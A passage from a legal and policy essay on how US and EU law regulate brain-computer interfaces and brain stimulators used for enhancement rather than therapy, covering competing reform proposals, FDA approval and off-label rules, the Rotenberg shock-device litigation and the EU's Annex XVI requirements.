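Binkley and colleagues use the term "spectrum use devices" for implants that could serve as therapy or enhancement, and doubt that anyone can separate the two uses. If a below-average IQ counts as a deficit, about half the population could ask for an implant to correct it. Conversely, some deaf people do not regard deafness as a disability, and for them a cochlear implant is an enhancement. Binkley and colleagues conclude that every BCI will have some therapeutic claim, "however thin", and could also count as an enhancement device.

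They accept that the FDA can measure an implant's complications and its effect on memory, but they object to the next step, in which someone decides what the improvement is worth. A person with ALS who rejects the stigma of disability may see little benefit in moving better, while a young computer engineer may place a high value on better cognition.

Binkley and colleagues propose that legislation create a new federal committee or regulatory body with "humanistic aims". It would weigh the risks and benefits to society as well as to the user, and help regulate the "nature, scope, and use" of brain-computer interfaces. One of its concerns would be a split between enhanced and ordinary people. They reject the idea of reviving a US presidential bioethics commission, which they think would be too political and lack legitimacy.

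The five-page article leaves out a lot, including who would sit on the body and whether it could refuse an implant that the FDA had found safe. It is also inconsistent about which responsibilities the FDA would keep. According to the summary, the agency should not oversee BCIs. In a later passage, the new body would judge safety and effectiveness as well, and in the closing paragraph it would "assist". If the body took over completely, a company with an implant for paralysis would have to satisfy a new agency with no experience of reviewing devices, since every BCI counts as a spectrum device, and Saver and Saver's warning about overdeterrence would fully apply.

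Binkley and colleagues say the FDA should not base approval on any one notion of what is good for a person. But the proposed federal body, with its "conception of what 'good' means for society," would have the same problem on a larger scale, as they partly admit when they call this difficult in a pluralistic country. It would also be political by nature, however Congress chose its members.

### Extending device law to healthy buyers

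Seven years earlier, Maslen, Douglas and colleagues (2014) had argued for the opposite arrangement in *The regulation of cognitive enhancement devices*. They want existing medical device law to cover products that improve the thinking of healthy people. They write about European law and mostly about wearables, such as transcranial direct current stimulators and neurofeedback equipment, which shows users their own brain activity so they can learn to change it.

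Their main complaint is that the EU directive then in force, like US law, relied on the maker's stated purpose, which officials inferred from the label, instructions and advertising. A stimulator sold to gamers therefore had to meet only general product safety rules, which required no assessment before sale, even if the same stimulator counted as a medical device when sold to treat depression.

Defining devices by their effect on the brain would not easily fix this, because books and computer games change the brain too. Maslen and colleagues prefer that regulators keep a "positive list" of the types of product the law covers, starting with electrical and magnetic stimulators and neurofeedback equipment. However, a new kind of device could be on sale for some time before anyone added it to the list. The EU has since adopted part of the positive-list idea for some products with no medical purpose.

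Maslen and colleagues considered a separate regulator for enhancement and rejected it. The British Medical Association had suggested a Regulatory Authority for Cognitive Enhancements (RACE), while warning that statutory bodies are expensive and bureaucratic. Maslen and colleagues add that the same device is often used for both treatment and enhancement. They also cite the European Commission's point that regulators working under one law could not easily use reports of harm collected under another. This is a good practical reason to keep a single regulator, and Binkley and colleagues do not answer it.

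Both groups agree that the value of an enhancement varies from person to person. Maslen and colleagues observe that a better memory is worth more to an active researcher than to a retired gardener. But they conclude that experts should determine a device's effects and dangers, and buyers should then decide how much those facts matter to them. They think consumers should have more freedom to choose as medical need falls, because sick people are vulnerable and tend to accept whatever treatment doctors offer.

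The proposal divides enhancement devices into three levels of risk. Makers could sell low-risk devices without proof of benefit. For moderate-risk devices, they would have to show some benefit, but it would not have to clearly outweigh the risk. They could not sell high-risk devices. Makers would have to publish detailed evidence about risks and effects. Devices meant for children would have to pass the ordinary medical test, and an untrained adult who used an enhancement device on a child could face criminal penalties.

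### One implant under both proposals

Suppose an implant causes serious bleeding in 1 per cent of recipients and adds five words a minute to typing speed. These figures are illustrative. A paralysed user who types five words a minute with an eye tracker would reach ten, while a healthy typist would go from 50 to 55.

Under the scheme of Maslen and colleagues, the paralysed user's implant is an ordinary medical device. Regulators would weigh the bleeding risk against a doubling of speed for someone who has few other ways to write, and they might well approve it. For the healthy typist, the outcome depends on the level of risk. If regulators called the risk moderate, proof of the five extra words would be enough, and the typist would decide whether to have the implant. If they called it high, nobody could sell the implant for that use.

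Maslen and colleagues leave open where moderate risk ends and high risk begins. Their example of high risk is a device likely to cause seizures, and a 1 per cent chance of a serious bleed is hardly "likely". But if surgeons implanted the device in 20,000 people a year, the number Neuralink is aiming for by 2031, about 200 of them would have a serious bleed. It is hard to call that risk moderate when the gain is five words a minute. The implant would almost certainly fail the stricter test that European officials were then proposing for cosmetic implants, which allowed only minimal risk, whatever the benefits. Maslen and colleagues oppose applying that test to cognitive devices.

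Under the Binkley proposal, the FDA could confirm both figures, and the new body would then decide whether the gain was worth the risk. For the healthy typist, it would also have to consider the effects on society, perhaps including whether employers would come to expect the extra speed. It is impossible to predict what the body would decide for either user. Binkley and colleagues ask whether there should be a level of risk above which no such device is approved, but they do not answer.

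The proposals also differ on what happens if a maker seeks approval only for treating paralysis and a surgeon then implants the device in a healthy person. Maslen and colleagues would have regulators assess the use the maker claims. Apart from protecting children, they make no recommendations about how people use a device after buying it. The body that Binkley and colleagues propose would have some say over use, so it could in principle limit who receives the implant. This is the best feature of their proposal, although they do not develop it.

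Even a maker that applied for approval for use in healthy people might have only patients' data. According to the Commission, ethics boards would be unlikely to let companies run clinical studies of implants with no medical purpose. Companies would have to rely on data from similar medical devices, and Maslen and colleagues accept this. The 1 per cent figure for the typist would then be based on data from paralysed people.

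### Products the FDA already approves for healthy people

The FDA has never regulated only products for the sick. The law professor Patricia Zettler points out in *Non-Therapeutic Uses and the FDA* (2018) that it also reviews purely cosmetic breast implants and drugs that remove frown lines. The agency has also approved lasers for eye surgery and injectable fillers for wrinkles. If it can judge these products, the claim that it cannot judge a brain implant for healthy people is weaker.

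Laser eye surgery is the weakest of these precedents. Most patients have short sight or a similar defect, which glasses also correct, so the operation is closer to therapy than to enhancement.

Breast implants are a much better comparison. The FDA approved silicone implants for cosmetic augmentation in 2006. A healthy woman accepts an operation, and possibly more later, for a result whose value only she can judge. Cosmetic use was a stated purpose, so the agency had to decide whether the risk was acceptable for healthy women. Zettler describes an approach that counts subjects' own evaluations as part of the evidence of effectiveness for non-therapeutic uses. The FDA could do the same with the typing implant by asking healthy volunteers after a year whether they would have it again, which would not require regulators to decide what makes a life good.

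This seriously weakens the claim that the FDA cannot deal with subjective benefits. However, a brain implant that altered mood or personality might also alter its owner's opinion of it, whereas someone with a breast implant judges it with the same mind as before. The agency would therefore need more than a satisfaction survey for brain implants. Families' reports and tests from before the operation would help.

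The precedents do not answer the concern about enhancement's effects on society. The FDA did not have to decide whether cosmetic surgery was good for the country. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 34 per cent of Americans thought that elective cosmetic surgery took technology too far (UPI, 2016), and the products stayed on sale. Supporters of Binkley and colleagues can say that this is the omission they object to. It is a reason for Congress to debate the social effects of enhancement, perhaps with expert advice, but a weak reason to take device review away from the FDA.

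### What the public thinks

*AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports a Pew survey of Americans from November 2021. In it, 56 per cent thought the widespread use of brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. Most of the others were unsure. Saver and Saver cite another finding from the same set of questions, that 83 per cent wanted the chips tested more strictly than medical devices.

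Pew recruits its survey panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the adult population. A random half (5,107) of the 10,260 participants answered the questions about brain chips. The survey's *Methodology* gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the full sample, which implies about 2.3 for the half. The cumulative response rate, which accounts for people who refused to join the panel or later left it, was only 3 per cent. A bigger limitation is that 62 per cent had heard nothing about such chips, so many people were reacting to a two-sentence description.

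That description mentioned only enhancement, so the 83 per cent figure is weaker evidence about implants for patients than Saver and Saver's use of it suggests. When Pew asked about particular purposes, 77 per cent favoured chips that would help paralysed people move, but only 25 per cent favoured searching the internet by thought. Opinion on turning thoughts into text was split, with 32 per cent in favour and 34 per cent against. That question did not mention patients, although BCI researchers are trying to do much the same for people who cannot speak.

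Pew also asked who should set the standards for using brain chips. Sixty-five per cent wanted a major role for the people receiving them and 64 per cent for the doctors implanting them, compared with 46 per cent for the companies and 44 per cent for federal agencies. These answers are closer to the position of Maslen and colleagues than to that of Binkley and colleagues, although Pew did not offer a new public body as an option. Asked to choose, 50 per cent worried more that government would regulate too little and 47 per cent that it would go too far. Since 83 per cent wanted stricter testing, at least 30 per cent must have wanted it while worrying more about too much regulation than too little. They may want strict tests followed by free choice. But 60 per cent expected most people to feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread, which makes it harder to assume, as Maslen and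 colleagues do, that healthy buyers would choose freely.

All this was more than two years before Neuralink first operated on a person. Newer surveys use different questions but show a similar pattern. For *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 UK adults between December 2023 and March 2024. Of these, 632 would consider an implanted BCI if they were completely paralysed, but only 103 would consider one to improve their memory or attention. This was a convenience sample, recruited mostly through an online panel, and two-thirds of the respondents were atheists. Pew Research Center found religious Americans much more hostile to brain chips, so the British figures probably overstate support. In *Computer chip technology*, Simeon (2024) reports a YouGov poll across 17 countries and territories in which 20 per cent would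 consider a brain chip, the same share that said they would want one in Pew's survey.

The most recent evidence is an experiment reported in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026). Each of 1,142 Germans received one of twelve descriptions of a wearable BCI. People were more willing to use a device that restored a lost ability than one that maintained or improved a normal ability, and most of the difference came from how fair and morally right they thought the use was. An earlier study in the same project changed only the user, not the device's purpose, and people accepted the device more readily when the user was disabled.

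## What United States law allows once a device is approved

In the American and British surveys, far more people accepted a brain implant for paralysis than one for a better memory. US device law makes a similar distinction, but mainly when a maker asks the FDA for permission to sell a device. After that, doctors decide who receives it, and the FDA's remaining powers are slow to use or untested.

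### How strict the first review is

A permanent brain implant will almost certainly need premarket approval, because it is a high-risk device unlike anything already on sale. The clinical trials behind such an approval usually end long before people stop using the device, and Saver and Saver think they are badly suited to showing how an implant affects personality, thinking and general health in the long run. The gap between the length of the trial and the years of use would be much larger for a healthy buyer. People with ALS, the group Neuralink's pivotal trial may recruit, usually die within two to five years of their first symptoms, so even a flawless trial in them could not show what an implant does to a healthy 30-year-old over four decades.

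Congress accepted some of this uncertainty on purpose. Since 1997, the "least burdensome" principle in device law has required the FDA to limit its requests for data and leave as much of the evaluation as possible until after the device is on sale.

The 510(k) route is easier. The maker must show that its device has the same intended use as an older device, called the predicate, and that any technical differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The predicate may have reached the market through the same kind of comparison, and so may the device before it. A new implant can therefore be several generations removed from the last device tested rigorously in a trial.

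The devices in such a comparison can differ considerably, as they did when the FDA cleared Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7-T on 30 March 2025 (FDA, 2025). A surgeon lays the device, a thin film with 1,024 platinum electrodes, on the surface of the brain to record its activity or stimulate it. Precision compared it with Ad-Tech's electrode strips and grids, which doctors use to find where seizures start. The largest Ad-Tech grid has 128 contacts, 10 millimetres apart. Precision's film has eight times as many, 0.4 millimetres apart, and its limit on electric charge per unit of area is two-thirds higher.

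The FDA accepted that none of this raised new questions. The evidence came from laboratory tests, a usability study and a study of 16 pigs that carried either Precision's film or Ad-Tech's electrodes for one or six weeks. Inflammation was similar in both groups and had subsided by the sixth week. The FDA's summary lists no clinical trial.

That is defensible for the cleared use, which is limited to less than 30 days in a hospital or similar setting. The film has no software or wireless link and connects by cable to ordinary EEG equipment, so a patient could not go home with it. According to MedTech Dive, Precision called the decision the first clearance for a company developing a next-generation wireless BCI, but the cleared product itself is neither wireless nor a BCI.

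Precision plans to use the array in a BCI that is in development. A permanent version would have a different intended use, so the company could not rely on the same comparison. The first permanent BCI to win premarket approval also could not serve as a predicate for others unless the FDA moved that type of device into a lower class. Chains of equivalence are therefore a bigger concern for some stimulators and temporary electrodes than for the implants that Neuralink and its rivals want to sell.

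The Breakthrough Devices Program can speed up either route. To qualify, a device must be expected to improve the treatment or diagnosis of a grave condition and meet one other criterion, such as using a breakthrough technology or having no approved alternative. In its guidance, the FDA accepts more uncertainty about these devices because patients benefit from earlier access and controls after sale can support the decision. Neither reason applies well to healthy buyers, who lose little by waiting and would probably not be included in the follow-up studies.

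### What doctors may do with an approved device

The 1997 act that introduced the least burdensome principle also wrote doctors' freedom to use devices off label into law. Under 21 U.S.C. 396, the FDA may not interfere when a practitioner chooses a legally marketed device to treat a patient for "any condition or disease", as long as the practitioner has a legitimate professional relationship with the patient.

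A healthy person who wants to type faster has no disease, and it is a stretch to call ordinary typing speed a condition. Read literally, Section 396 may therefore not protect a surgeon who implants a device purely for enhancement. But the section restricts the FDA and is not what allows doctors to practise, so the agency would still have to find a rule that the surgeon had broken. Its powers apply mainly to devices and the companies that sell them.

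Congress has gone further for one drug, human growth hormone, making it a crime to distribute it for any human use other than treating a disease or recognised medical condition for which the health secretary has authorised it. The law was clearly aimed at use by athletes and people hoping to slow ageing. No comparable law exists for brain implants, but this one shows that Congress can forbid an enhancement use while still allowing the medical one.

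The second sentence of Section 396 gives the FDA a better tool by preserving its authority to restrict the sale or distribution of a device as a condition of approval. When approving an implant for ALS, the FDA could require the maker to supply it only to centres that confirm the diagnosis. A surgeon or manufacturer might argue that this interferes with medical practice, but the text allows restrictions on supply. Such a restriction is the only measure in current device law that could stop drift before the first operation.

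But a strict condition would keep the implant from people paralysed by a spinal injury until the maker had run another trial, and many children with epilepsy currently get stimulators through off-label use. The FDA could instead write a looser condition that allowed any patient with severe paralysis and excluded people with no impairment, which seems better to me.

### What the maker may say

Makers have less freedom than doctors. If a company's promotion gives a device an intended use that the FDA has not authorised, selling the device for that use is illegal. The FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales, and prosecutors can bring charges.

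Under the FDA's rules, evidence of a device's intended use can include advertising and the spoken or written statements of a company's representatives, so Musk's podcast remarks could count. But the FDA would have to connect them to the product on sale, and a forecast that augmentation may follow once thousands of people have used the implant for years is weak evidence of what the current device is intended for. An offer to implant healthy customers now would be strong evidence. Since 2021 the rules have made clear that a company's knowledge that doctors use its device for an unapproved purpose does not by itself give the device a new intended use. A maker could keep filling orders from a surgeon known for operating on healthy people, provided it did nothing to encourage him.

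Courts have further narrowed the limits on promotion. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted a medicine for unapproved uses. The majority held that the government could not prosecute him for truthful speech about a lawful off-label use. The decision binds federal courts in only three states, and companies everywhere still face penalties for false or misleading claims.

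The FDA's January 2025 guidance describes what companies may send to doctors about unapproved uses. If a company follows it, the FDA does not intend to treat the material alone as evidence of a new intended use. Companies may share journal articles, clinical guidelines and their own presentations of published studies. The studies should be scientifically sound, and the company should state that the FDA has not authorised the use. The company should also keep the material separate from its advertising and avoid persuasive techniques such as celebrity endorsements. The guidance applies to communication with health professionals who treat patients, so it does not protect campaigns aimed at the public.

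At present it would be of little use to a company that wanted surgeons to implant its device in healthy people, because there are no sound studies of long-term BCIs in healthy people to send them. The one healthy recipient DJ Seo expects by about 2030 would hardly change that. A small trial might change it, and the company could then distribute the results without applying for approval of the new use.

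### Whether the FDA can ban one use

The FDA's power to ban one use of a device was tested on a device unrelated to enhancement. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, treats children and adults with developmental disabilities and behavioural problems. Some of its clients injure themselves or attack other people. Staff attach electrodes to these clients' skin and, when they see the behaviour, deliver a two-second shock by remote control. No other facility in the country is known to do this. In 2024 the FDA estimated that about 50 people had treatment plans that included the device (Al-Faruque, 2024, *FDA tries again to ban electrical stimulation devices*).

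The fullest account of the case is *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, by Li, Siddiqui and Gibbs. Gibbs represented the centre in the lawsuit, and the account gives more space to the centre's safeguards than to its critics. It nonetheless establishes that the FDA had itself cleared the use it later tried to ban. Shock devices of this type were on sale before the 1976 device law, and the FDA placed them in Class II three years after it. In 1994 the centre obtained 510(k) clearance for patients whose self-injury was severe and had not responded to other treatment.

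In 2012 the FDA warned the centre that the models it was using differed from the cleared one and needed a new application. A panel of outside advisers that met in April 2014 was closely divided on a ban, but agreed unanimously that existing treatments could not adequately help some of these patients. The FDA proposed a ban in 2016 and made it final in March 2020. It cited burns, tissue damage, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, among other harms. The rule, the FDA's *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020), covered devices already in use as well as new ones. It did not cover similar devices for people who wanted to stop smoking or biting their nails.

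The centre sued, together with parents and guardians of its clients. The law let the FDA ban a device that presented "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". The court had to decide whether the agency could ban a device for one purpose and leave it on sale for others, given that Section 396 protects doctors' use of any legally marketed device.

In July 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the centre by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a shock device still lawfully sold to smokers was a legally marketed device, so doctors could also prescribe it to treat self-injury. The FDA argued that a device is defined by its use, so a shock device for self-injury would no longer be legally marketed after the ban. Katsas replied that the law would then protect doctors only when they used a device for its authorised purpose, which would make the protection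 meaningless. He also rejected the argument that an agency that can ban a device altogether must also be able to ban it for particular uses.

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, disagreeing that Congress had given the FDA an all-or-nothing power to ban devices. He thought the phrase "legally marketed device" had more than one possible reading, and under the Chevron doctrine, courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. He thought a limited ban was plainly reasonable because Congress already allowed a complete one. The full court declined to rehear the case that November.

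Congress responded to the ruling in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022, which lets the FDA ban one use of an implant without taking it away from patients. Under the amended law, a device banned for one use no longer counts as legally marketed for that use, so Katsas's main argument no longer applies. The amendment became more important in 2024, when the Supreme Court overturned Chevron, the basis of Srinivasan's dissent.

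The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024, and public comments closed that May. Two years later, Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that a decision was due within the month. No decision came, and in July the federal government's new regulatory agenda moved the target to November, according to Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*. Agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). The ban was not on the White House's late October list of rules under review (*Executive Order Review Search Results*), although not every rule needs that review. By early December there was no sign of a final rule. The centre is still allowed to use the shocks, more than ten years after the ban was first proposed.

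### How the new power would apply to enhancement

In some ways, a ban on implants for healthy people would be easier to justify than the ban on shocks. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the benefit, and Katsas himself accepted that each use of a device has its own balance of risk and benefit. The Rotenberg parents could say that nothing else had stopped their children from hurting themselves, whereas a healthy person who wants a faster connection to a computer can already use a keyboard.

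The FDA has only ever banned two devices, artificial hair fibres in 1983 and powdered medical gloves in 2016. The hair fibres were also an implant for people who were not ill, which clinics inserted into the scalp to hide baldness.

An off-label implant would raise a question about intended use that the shock case did not. The Rotenberg center obtained the clearance for its own device and was the only place that used it, so the device's purpose was clear. With an off-label implant, the maker would say that the device was for ALS, and only the surgeon would intend enhancement. The 2022 amendment refers to intended uses, which normally means the maker's. The FDA could argue that the surgeon's purpose also counts, but no court has decided this.

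Banning a device can also be slow, because the FDA normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and issue a final rule. It can make a proposed ban take effect at once if the danger is direct and substantial, but it would need evidence of that danger. And a ban cannot do much for people who already have the implant. Staff at the Rotenberg center could take off a client's electrodes in a minute, but an implant is harder to remove.

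States can act without waiting for the FDA. The judges in the majority noted that states have traditionally regulated medicine. Massachusetts already places heavy conditions on the shocks. According to Li and colleagues, a clinician must document that other treatments have failed, two committees must approve the plan, and the patient or guardian must consent in writing. A judge then reviews the consent, with a separate lawyer representing the patient. A state worried about brain implants in healthy people could impose similar conditions, but a determined buyer could travel to another state.

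### Why an implant cannot be a wellness product

A company might avoid review altogether by selling its device for healthy living. Under its general wellness policy, the FDA does not enforce device requirements on low-risk products whose makers do not claim to treat or diagnose disease. The FDA does not object to enhancement itself if the product is safe enough, and the policy has long accepted claims about concentration, problem-solving and other kinds of mental acuity. A headband that records brain activity and is sold to improve focus can therefore qualify, and some companies already rely on this policy.

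In January 2026 the FDA widened the policy to cover non-invasive wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose, for example with light sensors, if the maker offers the figures only for wellness. The maker may not present the product as a substitute for an authorised medical device or use the readings to direct treatment. The change helps makers of watches and rings, and perhaps makers of headbands that estimate sleep or stress.

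The FDA's general wellness policy covers only low-risk products, which excludes anything invasive or implanted, whatever its maker claims. That is sensible, because a brain infection is just as dangerous whether the owner wanted the implant to treat ALS or to play games. The policy also excludes some worn devices. Its 2019 version gave the example of a neurostimulator sold to improve memory, which was not low-risk because of the danger from electrical stimulation.

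An implant for healthy people would also legally remain a medical device. The statutory definition includes products intended to affect the structure or any function of the body, even if they have nothing to do with disease. A company that openly sold a brain implant for enhancement would therefore need approval for that use. Without that approval, the implant could lawfully reach healthy Americans only through a trial or through doctors using it off label.

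### Whether the FDA would notice

If doctors began giving an approved implant to healthy people, the FDA might not find out for some time. Manufacturers, hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths, serious injuries and major malfunctions that involve a device. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. Saver and Saver see this as a serious gap, since a doctor outside a hospital may learn of a problem before anyone else. They add that even those who must report often do not, because reports take time and the FDA has not enforced the rules consistently.

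Even complete reporting would be a poor way to detect drift, because the reports are about harm and most healthy recipients might suffer none. Suppose surgeons fit 2,000 implants a year, the volume Neuralink expects soon after approval. Suppose also, for illustration, that 100 of them go to healthy people and that 1 per cent of all recipients have a serious bleed. The FDA would receive about 20 reports of bleeding a year, and about one would concern a healthy person. The other 99 healthy recipients would not appear in those reports.

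The FDA has stronger tools for high-risk implants. It can require a follow-up study as a condition of premarket approval. For many devices meant to stay in the body for more than a year, it can also order active surveillance, which may involve a new randomised trial, a study that follows groups of patients or an analysis of medical records. Such studies would normally follow people with the approved condition. Medical records are hard to use because insurers and hospitals do not record the FDA's unique device identifiers in their own systems. The agency can order a manufacturer to keep a list of people who have its implant, so that the manufacturer can find them in a recall, but the manufacturer does not have to record why each person received it.

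Adding the reason for each implantation to the public register that Saver and Saver propose would fix much of this. Alternatively, the FDA could make approval conditional on the maker reporting every off-label implant. A BCI maker would be well placed to do this because decoders need regular recalibration, so the company is likely to stay in contact with its users.

### One healthy buyer

Suppose the FDA approves an implant for people with ALS, and a year later a healthy software engineer offers to pay a neurosurgeon to give her one.

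No federal rule forbids the surgeon to agree, unless the FDA restricted supply when it approved the device. He must obtain her informed consent and meet the standard of care in his state, which broadly means doing what a competent surgeon would do. If she had a stroke, he would have trouble persuading a jury that a competent surgeon would have opened a healthy skull with no evidence of benefit. His licensing board could discipline him even if nothing went wrong. But boards and courts mostly act on complaints, which a satisfied engineer would not make.

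The hospital can stop him more easily. It decides which operations its surgeons may perform, and it can have an ethics committee review unusual cases, though the law does not require this for off-label treatment. A university hospital would very probably refuse, since it would share the blame for a bad result. A private surgical centre that the surgeon partly owned would have less reason to refuse.

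The maker may sell the surgeon the implant as long as it has not promoted the use. In practice the maker can block the use, because the implant does not work without its software and it could decline to set up a decoder for anyone who did not have ALS. The general law does not require it to decline. If the surgeon worked in one of the clinics that Neuralink plans to run, the company would be in a much weaker legal position. It could hardly claim that it merely knew what independent doctors were doing, and the operations themselves would be evidence of a new intended use. Some states, including Texas and California, also restrict companies from employing doctors to practise medicine.

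Her insurer would almost certainly refuse to pay. Medicare can generally cover only what is reasonable and necessary to treat an illness or injury, and private policies usually have a similar condition. Patients can find this harder to get past than the FDA, as people with obsessive-compulsive disorder in Florida did. But a buyer with $50,000 can pay without insurance, so one more institution that might have examined the case never does.

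To do this responsibly, the surgeon could recruit ten healthy volunteers, write a protocol and publish the results. He would then need approval from an ethics board and, for a device this risky, the FDA's permission to run the study. He would need neither if he operated on the same ten people as private patients with no plan to study them.

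## How Europe, Britain and China treat brain devices with no medical purpose

US device law covers a brain implant even if its maker sells it purely for enhancement. Europe's definition of a medical device is narrower because it requires a medical purpose. In *Brain Products v BioSemi*, a 2012 case about a system for recording brain activity, the EU's Court of Justice held that equipment for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use. A product sold for concentration or gaming would therefore fall outside European device law if the law made no exceptions.

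The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, lists six groups of products without a medical purpose in Annex XVI, including coloured contact lenses, skin fillers, equipment for removing fat and brain stimulators. The regulation applies to these products only once the European Commission has written common specifications, meaning detailed safety requirements, for them. The Commission did this in December 2022 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* (2022), which has applied since June 2023. A second regulation, adopted on the same day (European Commission, 2022), moved brain stimulators without a medical purpose from the lowest of the EU's four risk classes, Class I, to the highest, Class III.

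### What the maker of a stimulation headset must show

A company that sells such a headset to gamers now has to satisfy a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to certify devices. The company must list the hazards of normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimate how likely and severe each harm is. It must then reduce the risks in a fixed order, starting with the design and relying on warnings and training only as a last resort. According to *From speculation to regulation* (Rethwilm, Litschel and colleagues, 2026), the required measures for brain stimulators include limits on the settings, automatic shut-off and alarms.

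The company also needs clinical data, and with very few exceptions a Class III device needs its own clinical investigation. The Commission reasons that trials in patients generally cannot replace trials of a product with no medical purpose. During the 2014 debate in which Maslen and colleagues took part, officials still expected makers of implants without a medical purpose to rely on patients' data. The current requirement is also a clear advantage over off-label use, because the product must be tested for the use buyers will make of it. The company has to show that the product performs as claimed, but not that it benefits health, and the instructions must describe the non-medical effect a buyer can expect.

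A concentration headset has no medical benefit to weigh against its risks, so the Regulation limits the risk itself. The product must present no risk, or no more than the maximum consistent with a high level of health protection. Under the more exact common specifications, any remaining harm must be temporary and must not require medical or surgical treatment to prevent life-threatening illness or permanent impairment.

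Read literally, the ceiling ignores probability. Suppose one headset gives half its users a headache for an hour, and another leaves one user in ten million with a permanent tremor. Only the first could pass. Rethwilm and colleagues, drawing on the lawyers Bublitz and Ligthart, criticise the rule for this reason. They add that the same ceiling applies to cosmetic implants, although any operation carries a small risk of fatal infection. The specifications address this by letting a manufacturer justify a risk above the ceiling, but they set no clear standard for the justification, so the result depends heavily on who assesses it.

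Europe's strict rule for enhancement could also encourage drift, because it gives makers a new reason to start with medical approval. A stimulator sold as a treatment is in Class IIa or IIb, while a technically identical one sold for concentration is in Class III. If the maker claims both purposes, the stricter requirements apply. A company that wanted both groups of customers could therefore save money by certifying its headset only as a treatment and letting healthy people find it. It could not advertise the second use, because the Regulation forbids makers to suggest purposes that their certification does not include.

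### Why researchers objected

Researchers objected mainly to the evidence behind the regulation. In July 2022 six member states, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, asked the Commission to reclassify brain stimulators and supplied five sources. Rethwilm and colleagues traced all twelve side effects named in the regulation to two of those sources, an article by Maslen and colleagues and its companion paper, which are works of ethics and law rather than safety reviews. The regulation lists the effects in almost the same order. The five sources linked only five of the twelve effects to the kinds of stimulator that the regulation covers, and most of the others came from passages on neurofeedback or other techniques. For the most alarming effect, atypical brain development, the Maslen article cited a paper that did not study stimulation but described how the front of the brain develops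 and what happens when it is damaged.

PlatoScience, a Danish manufacturer of stimulators, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. She found in her *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* that the Commission had checked whether the sources supported the request but not whether they were up to date. Most dated from 2013 and 2014. The Commission agreed to ask its scientific committee on health and emerging risks (SCHEER) for an opinion.

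After evaluating 907 sources, SCHEER gave a preliminary opinion that magnetic and electrical stimulation are safe under professional supervision and current safety guidelines. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Public consultation*, the committee also found little information on non-medical use and was concerned about people stimulating their own brains at home with do-it-yourself devices. The consultation closed in February 2026, and Rethwilm and colleagues still described the opinion as preliminary in August.

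All this weakens the Commission's 2022 case more than it weakens the decision to regulate. The good safety record comes largely from laboratories and clinics, whereas a headset owner may use the device every day for years unsupervised. Antal, Luber and colleagues (2022), in *Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement*, report an expert consensus that electrical stimulation for enhancement is safe as long as people follow tested protocols. They also accept that researchers have not fully explored the long-term effects of uncontrolled home use. That is a good reason for caution, though perhaps not for the highest risk class. Rethwilm and colleagues argue that Class IIb would fit the Regulation's logic better.

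PlatoScience told the Ombudsman that it was not trying to change the class for non-medical products. It feared that ethics boards and notified bodies would apply the list of side effects to research and treatment as well. Rethwilm and colleagues describe one case in which an ethics committee came across the list and suspended all its decisions on studies with these stimulators, including medical ones. Rethwilm and colleagues want separate requirements for consumers, commercial professionals and researchers, which would address most of PlatoScience's complaint while keeping strict rules for headsets sold to the public.

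### Four enhancement products under the European text

The brain stimulation group in Annex XVI covers equipment that applies "electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields that penetrate the cranium" to change the activity of neurons. This is a better safeguard for some products than for others, even if every maker advertises the same benefit.

The text clearly covers a stimulation headset that passes a weak current through the scalp. It probably doesn't cover an ultrasound headset, because sound is neither a current nor an electromagnetic field. The rules apply to products on the market, so they also don't cover someone who builds a stimulator at home for about €50.

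A recording headset is outside the annex because it applies no current or field to the brain. After *Brain Products*, it is also outside the ordinary definition of a device unless the maker claims a medical use. General product safety and data protection law still apply, but nobody has to assess the headset before sale, which is reasonable as far as physical safety goes.

An **implant that stimulates** the brain is probably outside the annex, although it is the most dangerous of these products. Its current starts inside the skull, so it is hard to say that the current penetrates the cranium, and the preamble to the common specifications excludes electrodes and sensors introduced into the body. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Annex XVI Products* (2023) confirms that the specifications for brain stimulators do not apply to invasive devices.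 Another group in the annex includes products that surgeons place in the body, but only to change its anatomy or fix body parts together, and the specifications for that group exclude powered implants. The Regulation does not apply to an Annex XVI product without common specifications.

Some doubt remains about this third product because the guidance is not binding and the ordinary definition of a medical device includes products that modify a physiological process. A court could decide that a brain stimulator does this even in a healthy person. But the judges in *Brain Products* required a medical purpose when interpreting very similar words, so a maker would have a good argument that its implant was not a medical device.

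The case for covering an **implant that only records** is even weaker, because it stimulates nothing and the preamble mentions sensors as well as electrodes. This is the product most like the one Neuralink is testing. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, a 2025 paper, finds that the EU has deferred regulating implants without a medical purpose, and that no country has clear and specific rules for them.

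The result is hard to defend. A company needs clinical data to sell a new concentration headset in Paris, but as the law is written, it could offer healthy people a recording implant with no device review. One likely explanation is that nobody sells such implants. The Commission considers common specifications unnecessary for products that do not appear to be on the EU market. It can write them later, but the first customers might already have had their operations by then.

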